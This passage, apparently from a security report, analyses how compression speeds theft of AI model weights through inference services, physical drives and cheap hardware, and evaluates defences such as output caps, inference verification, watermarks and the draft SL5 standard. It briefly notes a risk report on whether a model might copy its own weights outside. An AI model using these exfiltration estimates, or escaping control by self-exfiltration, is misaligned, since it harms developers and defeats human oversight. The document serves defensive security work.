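| 0.5 | 188 | 83% | 3.7 | 99.6% |

Lossless compression would help a thief little. The measurements in Cloudflare's *Unweight* imply a minimum of about 10.6 bits per weight, at which stealing the weights through a text-only service would still take almost 4,000 days. Ordinary 4-bit quantization shortens the theft much more, and compression to 1.15 bits provides most of the increase in the chance of success. If compression to 1.15 bits preserved a frontier model as well as it did Qwen2-1.5B, stopping there would make the theft take eight months longer than compressing further would on a text-only service, and five days longer on one with images.

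The starting point of 16 bits is also becoming dated, because many developers now run their models in compressed form. The Korean model A.X K2, for example, needs at least 646 GB of memory at 8 bits and 370 GB at 4 bits, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), which also found that the 4-bit version kept 99% of the 8-bit version's average score on eleven tests. A thief who breaks into servers running such a model finds weights that are already compressed, so compressing them further reduces their size by a smaller ratio than starting from 16 bits.

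A smaller ratio means that the developer has already done part of the compression. The theft takes no longer, because the compressed file is the same size. On a text-only service, a thief who copied a 4.5-bit model without compressing it further would need 1,688 days instead of 6,000, and could skip the retraining.

### The chance of detection

The least certain number in the model is the daily chance of detection. A chance of 0.1% a day implies that half of all thieves would go unnoticed for at least 693 days. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time to detection was much shorter in the intrusions that Google's security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025, at 14 days overall and 122 days for espionage. Those medians would correspond to daily chances of about 4.8% and 0.57%.

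| Median time to detection | Text, 16 bits | Text, 0.5 bits | Text and images, 16 bits | Text and images, 0.5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 693 days (Brown and colleagues) | 0.2% | 83% | 89% | 99.6% |
| 122 days (espionage cases) | Below 0.1% | 34% | 51% | 98% |
| 14 days (all cases) | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% | 0.3% | 83% |

Faster detection makes theft harder, but it can also make compression matter more. On a service with images and a median detection time of 14 days, the thief has almost no chance of stealing the full file but a very good chance of stealing one 32 times smaller. Under the original assumption, the same compression raised the chance only from 89% to 99.6%.

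Mandiant's figures probably overstate how quickly a developer would catch a capable state. They exclude undetected intruders and cover ordinary companies and attackers of all skill levels. Kutscher also describes a family of espionage software that stayed in place for almost 400 days. Many companies keep their logs for only 90 days, so the record of how an intruder got in would be gone by the end of such an intrusion or of the 188-day theft.

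Servers that run language models may be easier to watch than an office network. Brown and colleagues point out that these servers do one narrow job in a consistent format, which makes odd behaviour stand out. But the servers' demand for computing power varies a lot, which could mask an attacker's activity.

A fixed daily chance of detection is a simplification. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a thief who sends more data should be easier to catch, and that their model ignores this. It also ignores the computing power the thief must use on the developer's own machines to compress the weights, which the developer might notice. Both omissions make the theft look easier than it would be.

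### How much data can leave unnoticed

The other inputs multiply together, so an error in any of them changes the time as much as an equal change in compression. With 20,000 accounts instead of 200,000, every duration in the tables would be ten times longer.

The total volume of text looks reasonable. Ten pages a day for 100 million users comes to 3 TB. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a blog post about a related defence, estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day, and a reader commenting on the post suggests 1 to 10 TB for each data centre of a large provider. The reader gives the same range for the size of a frontier model's weights, and the 3.6 TB that Brown and colleagues assume falls within it.

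Ten pages per account is probably too low for people who use AI agents. The same post gives a rough figure of 0.7 GB a day for the text sent to a team of about 20 AI safety researchers, which is over 1,000 times as much per person. A few heavy accounts could therefore receive as much data as many light ones. For a developer looking for signs of theft, the total volume going to a suspicious group matters more than the number of accounts in it.

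The share that can carry stolen data depends on the defence. In tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) cut this share to below 0.5% by checking the model's answers against a trusted copy (*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*). If that measure is comparable with the 10% in the formula, the 188-day theft would take more than ten years, so the check would undo most of what the thief gained from compression. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) points out that such monitoring can reduce the share but never to zero, because the servers have to send answers to customers.

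A slow theft also leaves the thief with an older model. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish leaks that finish before anyone can react, leaks over days or weeks that leave time for a response, and leaks over months or years that may yield a model no longer worth having. Compression shortens the theft from months to days in the text-and-images case, and from 16 years to six months in the text-only case. UK AISI found that open-weight models took about six months to match the cyber abilities of the best closed models. A thief interested in those abilities might therefore do as well to wait for a free download, but one who wanted something that open-weight models lack would still gain from the theft.

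### Three defences built into the weights

Brown and colleagues tested three ways to protect the weights themselves. The first was to make a model harder to compress. Compression exploits patterns across the weights, so they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on another 100 million tokens with a penalty for such patterns:

penalty = the sum of (covariance of row i and row j)², over all pairs of different rows in a weight matrix

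The covariance measures how much two rows of weights vary together. Training is designed to keep the penalty low while preserving the model's performance, which pushes the rows towards being uncorrelated.

This made the weights 3% to 10% harder to compress. The effect was noisy, and it was largest and most consistent at low numbers of bits, which a thief would want to use. Even if the compressed file grew by the full 10%, the 188-day theft would take 206 days and its chance of success would fall from 83% to 81%. The measurements compare errors in the weights, so they do not show whether a thief who retrains the model would end up with a worse one.

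In the second defence, the developer keeps changing the weights. Many sets of weights give exactly the same answers, so the developer can switch between them at regular intervals without customers noticing. Pieces that a thief copies at different times then won't fit together. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris proposed the idea in 2023.

Brown and colleagues found that an attacker who knows about the defence can undo it. They recovered a working version of a single layer with little effort, but recovering the whole model at once was much harder. The defence may therefore make more work for an attacker, though they judge it insufficient alone. They also tried adding noise to the weights, which made recovery less accurate but lowered the model's MMLU score by 6%, and they expect a sophisticated attacker to get round that too.

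Compression also weakens this defence by shortening the theft, because the defence works only if the weights change many times during a theft. A developer who changed them once a week would interrupt a 118-day theft about 17 times, but might not interrupt a 3.7-day theft at all. The smaller the file, the more often the developer would have to change the weights.

The third defence, a forensic watermark, helps the developer trace a theft but doesn't slow it. The developer makes tiny changes to the weights of one layer that encode a 128-bit message, for example when and in which data centre that copy was in use. If the weights turn up elsewhere, the developer can read the message and work out where the theft took place. An error-correcting code makes the message recoverable even if some of its bits change.

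Adding the watermark took a tenth of a second on one Nvidia A100 chip. After further training on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the raw bits had changed, and the code recovered the whole message without error. Brown and colleagues consider this the most attractive of the three defences because it is effective and takes little compute.

That judgement depends on a mild test. In the main experiment, the thief compresses the model to about 1 bit per parameter and then retrains it on 1 billion tokens, over 800 times as many as in the watermark test. The test also did not include deliberate attempts to remove the watermark. To read the message, a developer needs access to the stolen weights, which it may get if the thief publishes or sells them, but not if a government runs the stolen model on its own closed network.

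## Limits on outgoing data as a defence

A developer can slow any theft over a network by capping how much data leaves the servers that hold the weights. If the only line out carries 100 GB a day, even a thief with full control of the servers can take no more than that each day. The cap has to leave room for customers' answers, so its strength depends on how large those answers are compared with the weights. The developer can compress the answers to allow a lower cap, but a thief can also compress the weights so that they take less time to steal.

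### Greenblatt's proposal

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt set out a detailed version of this defence in 2024, in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. It splits the service between an inner data centre, which holds the weights, and an outer one, which deals with customers:

1. The outer data centre receives a question and passes it in, along with an ID number and a random seed.
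2. The inner data centre writes the answer.
3. It compresses the answer with the help of a weaker model and sends out the compressed version.
4. The outer data centre uses its own copy of the weaker model to restore the text, and sends it to the customer.

The weaker model can be an open-weight model or an older one that the developer could accept losing. The outgoing data doesn't need to include the question, the hidden reasoning, or the drafts rejected when a model writes several answers and picks the best.

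Greenblatt imagines a building with one entrance, several independent monitors on the outgoing cables, and cables too slow to carry the weights out quickly even if the monitors fail. The cap is simple compared with most security systems. Roy Rinberg, who has worked on several related defences, estimates in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* that it needs fewer than 200 lines of code, or just a wire with low enough bandwidth. It also doesn't require anyone to read customers' text. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* makes the same point about limiting communication between groups of AI chips, which requires measuring only its amount and rate.

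### How much text a model sends out

Greenblatt expected the total output of a developer's best model to be at most a few orders of magnitude larger than its weights, and possibly smaller. A developer that ran the model on vastly more tokens than it was trained on would do better to spend some of that money on training a better model, so the model should process at most 100 times as many tokens in use as in training. Compute-efficient training uses about 20 tokens per parameter. Most of the tokens a model processes in use are input, which doesn't have to be sent out.

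The weights of a model with one trillion parameters take up 2 TB at 16 bits each. If the model processes 20 trillion tokens over its lifetime of use, as many as it was trained on, and writes a tenth of them at 2 bytes each, its output totals 4 TB. Tenfold compression would reduce that to 0.4 TB, so a connection with just enough capacity for the compressed output could not send all the uncompressed weights in that time. With 100 times as much use, the compressed output would be 40 TB, or 20 times the size of the weights.

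The argument is weaker for cheaper models. Developers train small models on far more text than is compute-efficient, sometimes with distillation, and then serve them to huge numbers of people. Greenblatt gives GPT-3.5 Turbo as an example. Such a model has a small file and heavy traffic, so a cap on outgoing data protects it much less.

Greenblatt also made an estimate for GPT-6, then two generations away, assuming 100 TB of compressed weights and enough output to write a short book for everyone on Earth, or 8 × 10^14 tokens. At an optimistic 0.1 bits per token, this output would compress to 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights. A later addition to the post projected about 2 × 10^14 tokens every six months, based on OpenAI's reported output.

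Traffic has grown about as fast as that projection, but model sizes have not. A reader of *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* cites 8.64 trillion tokens a day on OpenAI's API in October 2025. If a tenth of those were output, six months of output would come to 1.6 × 10^14 tokens, although this total covers all of OpenAI's API models. The same reader puts frontier models at 1 to 10 TB. The ratio of output to model size is therefore about 10 to 100 times worse for the defender than Greenblatt assumed.

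Reasoning models have partly reversed the decline in compute used for each token sent to a customer, because customers never see much of the text these models generate. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) estimates that OpenAI's o1 and o3 used more compute per token sent than the original GPT-4, even though they may be smaller.

Greenblatt gave compressing and restricting uploads about a 25% chance of providing, fairly cheaply, a strong guarantee that nobody could extract the weights without getting past the data centre's physical security, and about a 60% chance of at least being a useful layer of defence. These were guesses after 30 to 50 hours of thought and discussion, and Greenblatt disclaims expertise in security.

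### How long a cap protects the weights

Suppose that a model's weights take up M bytes and that its answers come to B bytes a day. If the developer compresses the answers by a factor of k, it can set the cap as low as B ÷ k bytes a day. A thief who compresses the weights by a factor of r has to move M ÷ r bytes, and can use some share f of the capped line. The time needed to move the whole file is

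T = (M ÷ r) ÷ (f × B ÷ k) = M × k ÷ (r × B × f)

Rinberg's post uses round figures of 1 TB for the weights and 1 TB a day for the answers. The table keeps the daily figure and assumes that the thief uses the line's full capacity (f = 1).

| File | Compression of answers (k) | Compression of weights (r) | Protected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB model | None | None | 1 day |
| 1 TB model | 10× | None | 10 days |
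| 1 TB model | 10× | 16× | 15 hours |
| 15 GB student | 10× | None | 3.6 hours |

In the third row, the thief's compression more than offsets the developer's. That row assumes that the weights start at 16 bits per parameter and still work at 1 bit. The best evidence that weights can work at 1 bit comes from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. If the 1 TB file already uses 4 bits per parameter, compressing it to 1.15 bits shrinks it by only 3.5×, and the cap protects it for almost three days.

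The student model in the last row has 30 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each. If the developer already serves such a model, a thief can take it in an afternoon. A developer therefore has to base the cap on the size of the smallest model whose theft would matter.

If no such student exists, the thief would have to train one on the developer's own chips. Greenblatt thought this would be very hard to do unnoticed, because it would occupy many chips for some time. It may now take fewer chips, since the on-policy stage of distilling Qwen's 8-billion-parameter model took 1,800 GPU-hours, or about a day on 75 chips. A developer that relies on a cap on outgoing data therefore also needs to know what its chips are being used to train.

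Private adapters are smaller still. An adapter is a set of extra weights that adjusts a model to a particular job. An organisation might run a public model on its own machines with a secret adapter. Rinberg's example is a 100 MB adapter behind a line that carries 1 GB a day. Someone could send the adapter out in 2.4 hours, or in about a day if the organisation compressed its outgoing text elevenfold.

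Rinberg's estimate that OpenAI produces 1 TB of output a day is rough. It starts from OpenRouter, a service that passes queries on to many companies' models and handled about 1 trillion tokens a day in November 2025. Rinberg put OpenRouter's output at 250 GB a day and guessed that OpenAI produced four times as much. But the post assumes 2 bytes per token and that half of the tokens are output, which would give 1 TB a day for OpenRouter and 4 TB for OpenAI. If only a tenth of the tokens were output, OpenAI's total would be about 0.8 TB, close to Rinberg's estimate.

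The reader who supplied the API figure instead used Google's traffic, which was about 1 quadrillion tokens a month in July 2025. If a tenth of those tokens were output and ten data centres shared them equally, each centre sent out 0.7 TB a day. The reader's extrapolation to early 2026 was 16 times higher. From these figures, the reader estimated that each data centre sends out 1 to 10 TB a day, and Rinberg largely agreed. If the weights are also 1 to 10 TB, and neither they nor the normal output are compressed, copying the weights out within a limit set at that volume would take between 2.4 hours and 10 days.

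Those figures are for a single data centre. A developer that serves a model from ten centres has ten capped lines, and a thief with access to all ten could take a tenth of the file from each. The total of the caps therefore has to be safe.

A thief who used the line's full capacity would cut off every customer, and someone would notice. But the cap has to be above average traffic to handle busy hours. If it is twice the average, a thief could achieve the times in the table using only the spare half, without displacing customers' answers. Rinberg suggests rate limits that allow short bursts but fix the total over a longer period, such as a day, which leaves less spare capacity.

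The cap only delays a theft, which gives other defences time to work. Without one, a thief who can copy everything in a single operation has no reason to fear discovery afterwards. A ten-day delay gives the developer a chance to respond, but it is shorter than the 14-day median that Mandiant found for detecting intrusions in 2025, so the developer would have to monitor this connection much more closely than most companies monitor their networks.

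A cap on outgoing data also doesn't stop an intruder from running the model on the servers that already hold it. Greenblatt considers this a serious problem, but much less harmful than theft of the weights.

### Compressing the answers

The compression method, arithmetic coding, uses few bits for tokens that the weaker model expects and many for tokens that surprise it. A token to which the weaker model gives probability q takes −log₂ q bits. That is 2 bits at 25%, 1 bit at 50% and about 0.01 bits at 99%. If p is the strong model's probability for each token, the average is

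bits per token = the sum of p × (−log₂ q) over all possible tokens

In the earlier example of a teacher and a student continuing "The cat sat on the", the average is 1.40 bits. The teacher's own randomness accounts for 1.16 bits. The other 0.24 bits are the KL divergence between the two models, the same quantity that distillation reduces. (The earlier figure of 0.17 used natural logarithms.)

A developer can therefore shrink its outgoing traffic by distilling the strong model into the weaker one. Greenblatt recommends this and also suggests training the strong model to write text that the weaker one finds predictable, as long as quality barely suffers. Sharing the random seed might reduce the data sent to roughly the KL divergence between the two models. However, the weaker model is outside the protection of the cap, so the better it imitates the strong model, the more of the strong model's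 ability a thief can obtain without breaking into the protected system.

Fabien Roger ran a first test for Greenblatt's post with small research models. When the larger model always chose its most likely token, the answers took less than 1 bit per token to store, compared with about 17 bits for a token's full number. Greenblatt thought 0.1 bits per token, the figure in the GPT-6 estimate, was unlikely without further measures.

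*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) tested several compression methods on text written by language models. It gives the compressed size as a fraction of the original, so 0.09 means k is about 11. The last column applies the formula to a 1 TB model with 1 TB of answers a day and a thief who does not compress the weights.

| Method | Text | Compressed size | Protected time |
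|---|---|---|---|
| gzip, an ordinary file compressor | Most text | 0.33 | 3 days |
| Arithmetic coding with a 7-billion-parameter model | Chatbot conversations | 0.18 | 5.6 days |
| The same, with adapters for different topics | Chatbot conversations | 0.09 | 11 days |
| A short rewrite, then arithmetic coding | Mathematics and programming answers | About 0.03 | About 33 days |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | Mathematics, science and programming problems | Below 0.004 | Over 250 days, if it always worked |

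The first three methods restore the text exactly. For the third, a program can choose the adapter using only the customer's question, which gives a ratio of 0.10. The detailed results for the rewrites were ratios of 0.034 to 0.039, or 26 to 29 days. Rinberg's post gives 20 days because it doubles a rounded figure of ten.

A rewrite changes what the customer receives, which matters little if they want the solution to an equation but more if they want a full explanation or a finished piece of writing. The tests used problems whose answers a program can check, so they are weak evidence about other kinds of work.

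Exact compression is also difficult in practice. The text will come out garbled unless both copies of the weaker model compute the same probabilities, and AI chips often round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. The developer also has to pay to run the weaker model on every answer, once to compress the answer and once to restore it.

None of these methods shrinks images, sound or video. One image a day for each account multiplies a text service's traffic by 51, according to Brown and colleagues' figures. If images left through the same connection as the text, the cap in the example would have to rise to about 50 TB a day, and someone could send out the 1 TB model in half an hour. The defence therefore works best if the developer generates images on servers that do not hold the language model's weights.

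### Ten yes-or-no answers

The most extreme method sends out only yes-or-no answers. Haiku, the smallest of Anthropic's three Claude 4.5 models, attempts a problem outside the protected servers, then generates ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt, such as whether a certain step is correct. Opus, the largest, answers each question from inside with a single bit, and Haiku revises its solution. Haiku doesn't need to send its questions in, because the protected servers can run their own copy of Haiku to generate the same ones.

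On the easier tests, this exchange corrected 23% to 72% of the problems that Haiku had got wrong and Opus could solve. On the harder tests, it corrected 7% to 38%. Rinberg and colleagues also ran a control in which Haiku answered its own questions and received nothing from Opus. The table compares the exchange with the control on six of the eight tests.

| Test | Problems | Corrected by Haiku alone | Corrected with ten bits from Opus |
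|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 110 | 19.1% | 23.3% |
| Geometry (MATH) | 51 | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| Number theory (MATH) | 12 | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 34 | 10.8% | 6.9% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 44 | 36.4% | 37.9% |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 206 | 6.5% | 7.9% |

Most of the improvement came from letting Haiku reason through the problems again. Across all eight tests, the bits from Opus changed the result by −4 to +9 points. The headline figure of 72% comes from 12 problems. According to Rinberg's post, Opus answered yes to every question in 31% of the successful cases. Asking 100 questions instead of ten improved results only slightly and inconsistently.

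Better questions might help, since when Opus also wrote them, the share corrected rose to 51.5% in programming and 13.1% on the expert questions. But Haiku, running outside, could not have produced those questions, so a real system would have to send them out too, which uses far more than ten bits. Yes-or-no answers are also a poor way to supply a fact that Haiku lacks, such as Rinberg's example of the square root of 17 to six decimal places.

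When the exchange failed, the developer would have to send the full answer with ordinary compression. Suppose the exchange worked for 40% of answers and the other 60% were sent at a compression ratio of 0.09. The average ratio would be about 0.055, and the 1 TB model would be protected for 18 days instead of 250.

### Checking answers against the model

Another defence limits how much stolen data the answers can contain. A model's weights, the customer's question and the random seed should together determine the answer. In the 2025 paper by Rinberg and colleagues, a trusted server therefore regenerates a random sample of logged answers with the same seed and compares the results. A compromised server that hides data in its answers has to send some tokens that the model would not have chosen, which the comparison can reveal.

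Even an uncompromised server can give different outputs for the same prompt, because its rounding varies with the workload and can change which of two nearly tied tokens it picks. The trusted server therefore estimates how likely each token is to result from this normal variation, and flags tokens whose likelihood falls below a threshold. To send out hidden data without being flagged, a thief can use only token choices that an uncompromised server might also have made.

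The check limits how much data an answer can hide. If A different answers to a question would pass, the one the server sends can carry at most log₂ A hidden bits. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens, and the check allows two possible tokens at 20 positions and only one at the rest. Then 2^20 answers would pass, so the answer can hide at most 20 bits. A thief who could choose every token freely could hide about 17,000 bits.

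Checking an answer takes less computing time than writing it, because the server can process all the tokens of a finished text at once. The figure of under 0.5% given earlier is for the largest of the four open-weight models tested, which ranged from 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. At that figure, stealing a 1 TB model with about 1 TB of traffic a day takes more than 200 days instead of one.

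The false-alarm rate is less clear, because the paper reports it as below 1% in the summary but as 0.01% in the main text. With a large provider's traffic, the difference could determine whether a security team has time to investigate what the check flags.

The gains from checking and compressing do not multiply. The 0.5% refers to uncompressed traffic, so at 1 TB a day a thief can hide up to 5 GB a day, however well the developer compresses its answers. A cap based on tenfold compression allows 100 GB a day. With both in place, the thief is limited to the smaller amount and needs 200 days to steal the uncompressed model, rather than the 2,000 days that multiplying the gains would give. If the thief compresses the weights 16×, the time falls to 12.5 days, and stealing the 15 GB student could take three.

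The cap is still useful because the check relies on more assumptions. A cap on a physical line limits outgoing data even when nobody has noticed the intruder. The check works only if the thief has not compromised the trusted server or the logs, the thief cannot predict which answers the server will sample, and every outgoing message has to match a recorded question. It also misses data that leaves by other means, such as the timing of messages or a stolen drive.

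Besides improving security, checking reveals bugs and unannounced changes to a model. Rinberg and colleagues cite tests in which a closely related method could detect almost perfectly, within 300 tokens, that a server was running a 4-bit copy instead of the original.

### Caps in use and in draft standards

Anthropic has limited outgoing data since May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security rules. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) calls these limits "preliminary" and describes them as more experimental than its other new measures. Anthropic expected to tighten them until even a thief who had compromised much of its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected. Applying the limits had already required Anthropic to find out which data was leaving and why. It also saw them as a step towards keeping weights on networks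 with no outside connection, if that became necessary.

The rules that led to these limits cover criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. They exclude sophisticated insiders and state attackers, the thieves most likely to have the skill and computing power for heavy compression.

By February 2026, Anthropic was also counting on the limits to contain its own models. Its risk report from that month considers whether Claude Opus 4.6 might copy its own weights to an outside server. The report states that the limits would make this harder to do and easier to catch, for instance because employees watch for jobs that use unusual amounts of bandwidth. But it rates the extra security around the weights as only a weak reason for confidence. It relies more on monitoring of the model's behaviour, the lack of signs that the model would try, and the limited harm the model could do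 if it succeeded.

According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic published a newer risk report in August that raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

The draft SL5 standard requires a hardware-enforced cap on outgoing data for its weight enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues state that this defence depends on the model being much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary. If it is not, the developer needs other controls.

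That condition is easier to meet at SL5 than on a public service, because the standard is mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research, which would use its best model internally. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest saving bandwidth by removing the model's reasoning from its answers, combining results before sending them, and moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave. The protected model could also send out only a plan for an experiment, which a less capable model outside would carry out.

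The draft leaves the limits open, to be set according to the size of the model and the expected attacker. The formula gives an idea of what they might be. The table starts from a model with one trillion parameters and shows the highest cap at which a theft would take a month or a year. The last column uses Rinberg's rough figure of 0.7 GB a day for a team of 20 AI safety researchers and assumes tenfold compression.

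| What the thief has to move | Cap for 30 days | Cap for one year | People the one-year cap could serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TB (16 bits per parameter) | 67 GB a day | 5.5 GB a day | About 1,600 |
| 500 GB (4 bits) | 17 GB a day | 1.4 GB a day | About 390 |
| 144 GB (1.15 bits) | 4.8 GB a day | 390 MB a day | About 110 |
| 15 GB (30-billion-parameter student at 4 bits) | 500 MB a day | 41 MB a day | About 12 |

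If a company capped outgoing data so that stealing the full 16-bit weights would take a year, it could still serve a large research staff, but a thief who compressed the weights to 1.15 bits per parameter would need only 26 days. A cap low enough to make stealing the compressed weights take a year leaves bandwidth for about 110 people. Protecting a small distilled model for a year leaves enough for a dozen, so a company with more users would have to move most of their work inside the enclave.

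A tight cap also hinders the developer's own work. Under the draft, each enclave has to fit in one building and cannot connect directly to other enclaves over a network, so training a model across several sites may become impractical. Any transfer too large for the cap has to travel on encrypted drives.

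## Carrying weights on drives and finding chips to run them

Limits on outgoing data don't stop someone from carrying the weights out of the building. A pocket-sized drive can hold many frontier models at full precision, so a thief gains little by compressing them first. Compression matters more afterwards, because it reduces the memory needed to run the model, and US export controls make the best chips hard to get in some countries.

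### How little room a model takes up

The largest solid-state drives now shipping hold 245 TB, and 512 TB drives are due in 2027 (Downing, 2026, *Enterprise SSD roadmaps examined*). Shops have sold fingernail-sized 1 TB memory cards since 2019.

| Model | Size at 16 bits | Share of a 245 TB drive | 1 TB cards needed at 16 bits | 1 TB cards needed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trillion parameters | 2 TB | 0.8% | 2 | 1 |
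| 1.8 trillion (Brown and colleagues' example) | 3.6 TB | 1.5% | 4 | 1 |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 5.6 TB | 2.3% | 6 | 2 |
| 9.7 trillion (the higher estimate for GPT-5.5) | 19 TB | 8% | 20 | 5 |

At 2 GB per second, a reasonable speed for a fast portable drive, copying 2 TB takes about 17 minutes and copying 500 GB takes about 4. A thief who has 17 minutes can copy the original weights and compress them later at home. But the network thief in Brown and colleagues' scenario has to compress the weights on the developer's machines, where someone might notice.

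Companies already fly this much data across borders. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held at least 80 TB of training data, which the engineers planned to use to train a model on rented Nvidia chips and then bring the model home. 80 TB is enough space for 40 uncompressed copies of a trillion-parameter model.

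### Rules for drives and staff in the draft SL5 standard

A drive looks the same whatever it holds, so a developer has to prevent the weights from being copied or make the copy useless. The draft SL5 standard tries to do both. Thiergart and colleagues would put all equipment that can reach the weights in "Red Zones", which follow the US government's construction rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. The draft bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones inside, and allows windows only where safety codes require them. Staff enter and leave through pairs of interlocking doors that stop one person from following another in.

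The company would also give every job one of five sensitivity levels. Only people at the top level could enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people would have to be present at all times. Sensitive operations on the weights would need two people's approval, including at least one top-level custodian. The company would rescreen staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Staff at the upper levels would have to report foreign contacts and travel, and those at the top level would also accept restrictions on later jobs.

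Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet people well enough to keep out a state's agents. They suggest that companies may need government help.

The cap on outgoing data creates a risk because any larger transfer has to go by drive. The draft requires encryption and "appropriate physical safeguards" for these drives but does not yet specify the safeguards. Encryption matters most, since a thief without the key cannot read the drive. The draft also calls for weights inside the servers to stay encrypted until they reach the AI chip. Current chips fall short of this because Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor for part of the protection, and chipmakers' security designs do not cover physical attacks.

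File size can still matter if the encryption fails. The building rules give guards up to five minutes to respond to an alarm in areas where staff keep protected material outside locked containers. At 2 GB per second, an intruder could copy 600 GB in that time. That is enough to hold a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter, but less than a third of the same model at 16 bits.

### Memory needed to run a model

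Anyone who has the weights still needs hardware with enough memory for them, plus working memory for each conversation:

memory = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8 + tokens × working memory per token

The working memory holds numbers that the model has already computed for earlier tokens, so that it does not have to compute them again. In a common design, it takes

2 × layers × numbers per layer × bytes per number

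for each token. A 30-billion-parameter model with 64 layers, 1,024 numbers per layer and 2 bytes per number therefore needs 0.26 MB per token, or about 8 GB for a conversation of 32,000 tokens. Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, stores these numbers in a more compact form and needs only about 0.07 MB per token, or 2 GB for the same conversation.

The table uses those figures. The A100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip from 2020, and its larger version has 80 GB of memory. The B300 is a much newer Nvidia chip, and a server with eight of them has over 2 TB.

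| Parameters | Bits per parameter | Weights | Total with working memory | Hardware with enough memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 16 | 60 GB | 68 GB | One A100 |
| 30 billion | 8 | 30 GB | 38 GB | Two gaming cards with 32 GB each |
| 30 billion | 4 | 15 GB | 23 GB | One gaming card with 32 GB |
| 1 trillion | 16 | 2,000 GB | 2,002 GB | 26 A100s, or one B300 server |
| 1 trillion | 8 | 1,000 GB | 1,002 GB | 13 A100s |
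| 1 trillion | 4 | 500 GB | 502 GB | 7 A100s |

Real 4-bit releases are somewhat larger. Kimi K2 Thinking, at 594 GB, needs eight A100s.

Memory capacity determines whether a model fits, and memory bandwidth limits how fast it can write. For each token, the hardware has to read all the weights which that token uses, so for a single conversation

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

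Running a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that uses 50 billion parameters per token requires reading 25 GB of memory per token if each parameter is stored in 4 bits. Apple's M2 Ultra, a desktop chip, comes with up to 192 GB of memory that it can read at 800 GB per second. Three machines with this chip could hold the model and generate at most 32 tokens per second, which is fast enough to read comfortably. At 16 bits, the model would need 11 machines and generate at most 8 tokens per second.

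Someone with even less hardware could leave the weights on a fast solid-state drive and read them as needed. At a read speed of 10 GB per second, the 4-bit model would generate a token every 2.5 seconds, or a page and a half in about 40 minutes. That might be enough for someone who wants a few answers, but it would be far too slow for agents.

### One copy or thousands of agents

An operator who wants thousands of agents needs much more computing power, and compressing the weights hardly reduces it. Suppose 10,000 agents use the same trillion-parameter model. Each writes 30 tokens a second and reads nine times as many, so together they process 3 million tokens a second. The model uses 50 billion of its parameters for each token and performs two operations per parameter, so the agents need 3 × 10^17 operations per second. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, can do about 10^15 per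 second at 16-bit precision. If it achieves 30% of that, the operator needs 1,000 H100s.

The memory requirement implies a similar number of chips. If each agent keeps 100,000 tokens in working memory, at 0.07 MB per token, the 10,000 agents need 70 TB. A thousand H100s, with 80 GB each, have 80 TB. One copy of the weights, spread across the chips, adds 2 TB at 16 bits or 0.5 TB at 4 bits. Quantizing the weights to 4 bits therefore saves only about 2% of the memory.

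Quantization can help large operators in other ways, because newer chips calculate faster with 4-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones and developers can also compress the working memory. Distillation cuts the number of operations directly. A student that uses 3 billion parameters per token would need about a seventeenth as many operations as this model, if it could do the same work.

### What US export controls measure

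The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of AI chips mainly by their speed. It calculates a chip's total processing performance (TPP) as

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same. An A100 has a TPP of about 5,000. Under rules from October 2023, exporting data-centre chips to China requires a licence if their TPP is at least 4,800, or at lower levels if their performance is high for their area. BIS controls high-bandwidth memory separately.

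TPP does not measure how large a model a chip can hold. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card exceeds the export-control threshold of 4,800 TPP, so in early 2025 the company introduced a slower version for China, which at first had the same 32 GB of memory. Either card can hold a 30-billion-parameter model at 4 bits.

Neither the M2 Ultra nor Nvidia's older V100 was under export control when Puri studied them. A V100 with 32 GB can also hold the 30-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. One M2 Ultra can hold gpt-oss-120b, which takes 65 GB, and four can hold Kimi K2 Thinking. Quantization thus lets uncontrolled hardware run trillion-parameter models, at least for a few users at a time.

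Until recently, a Chinese company could also rent controlled chips in another country, because US law did not stop cloud companies from selling computing power to Chinese customers (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to prevent companies from using remote access to get around limits on physical shipments.

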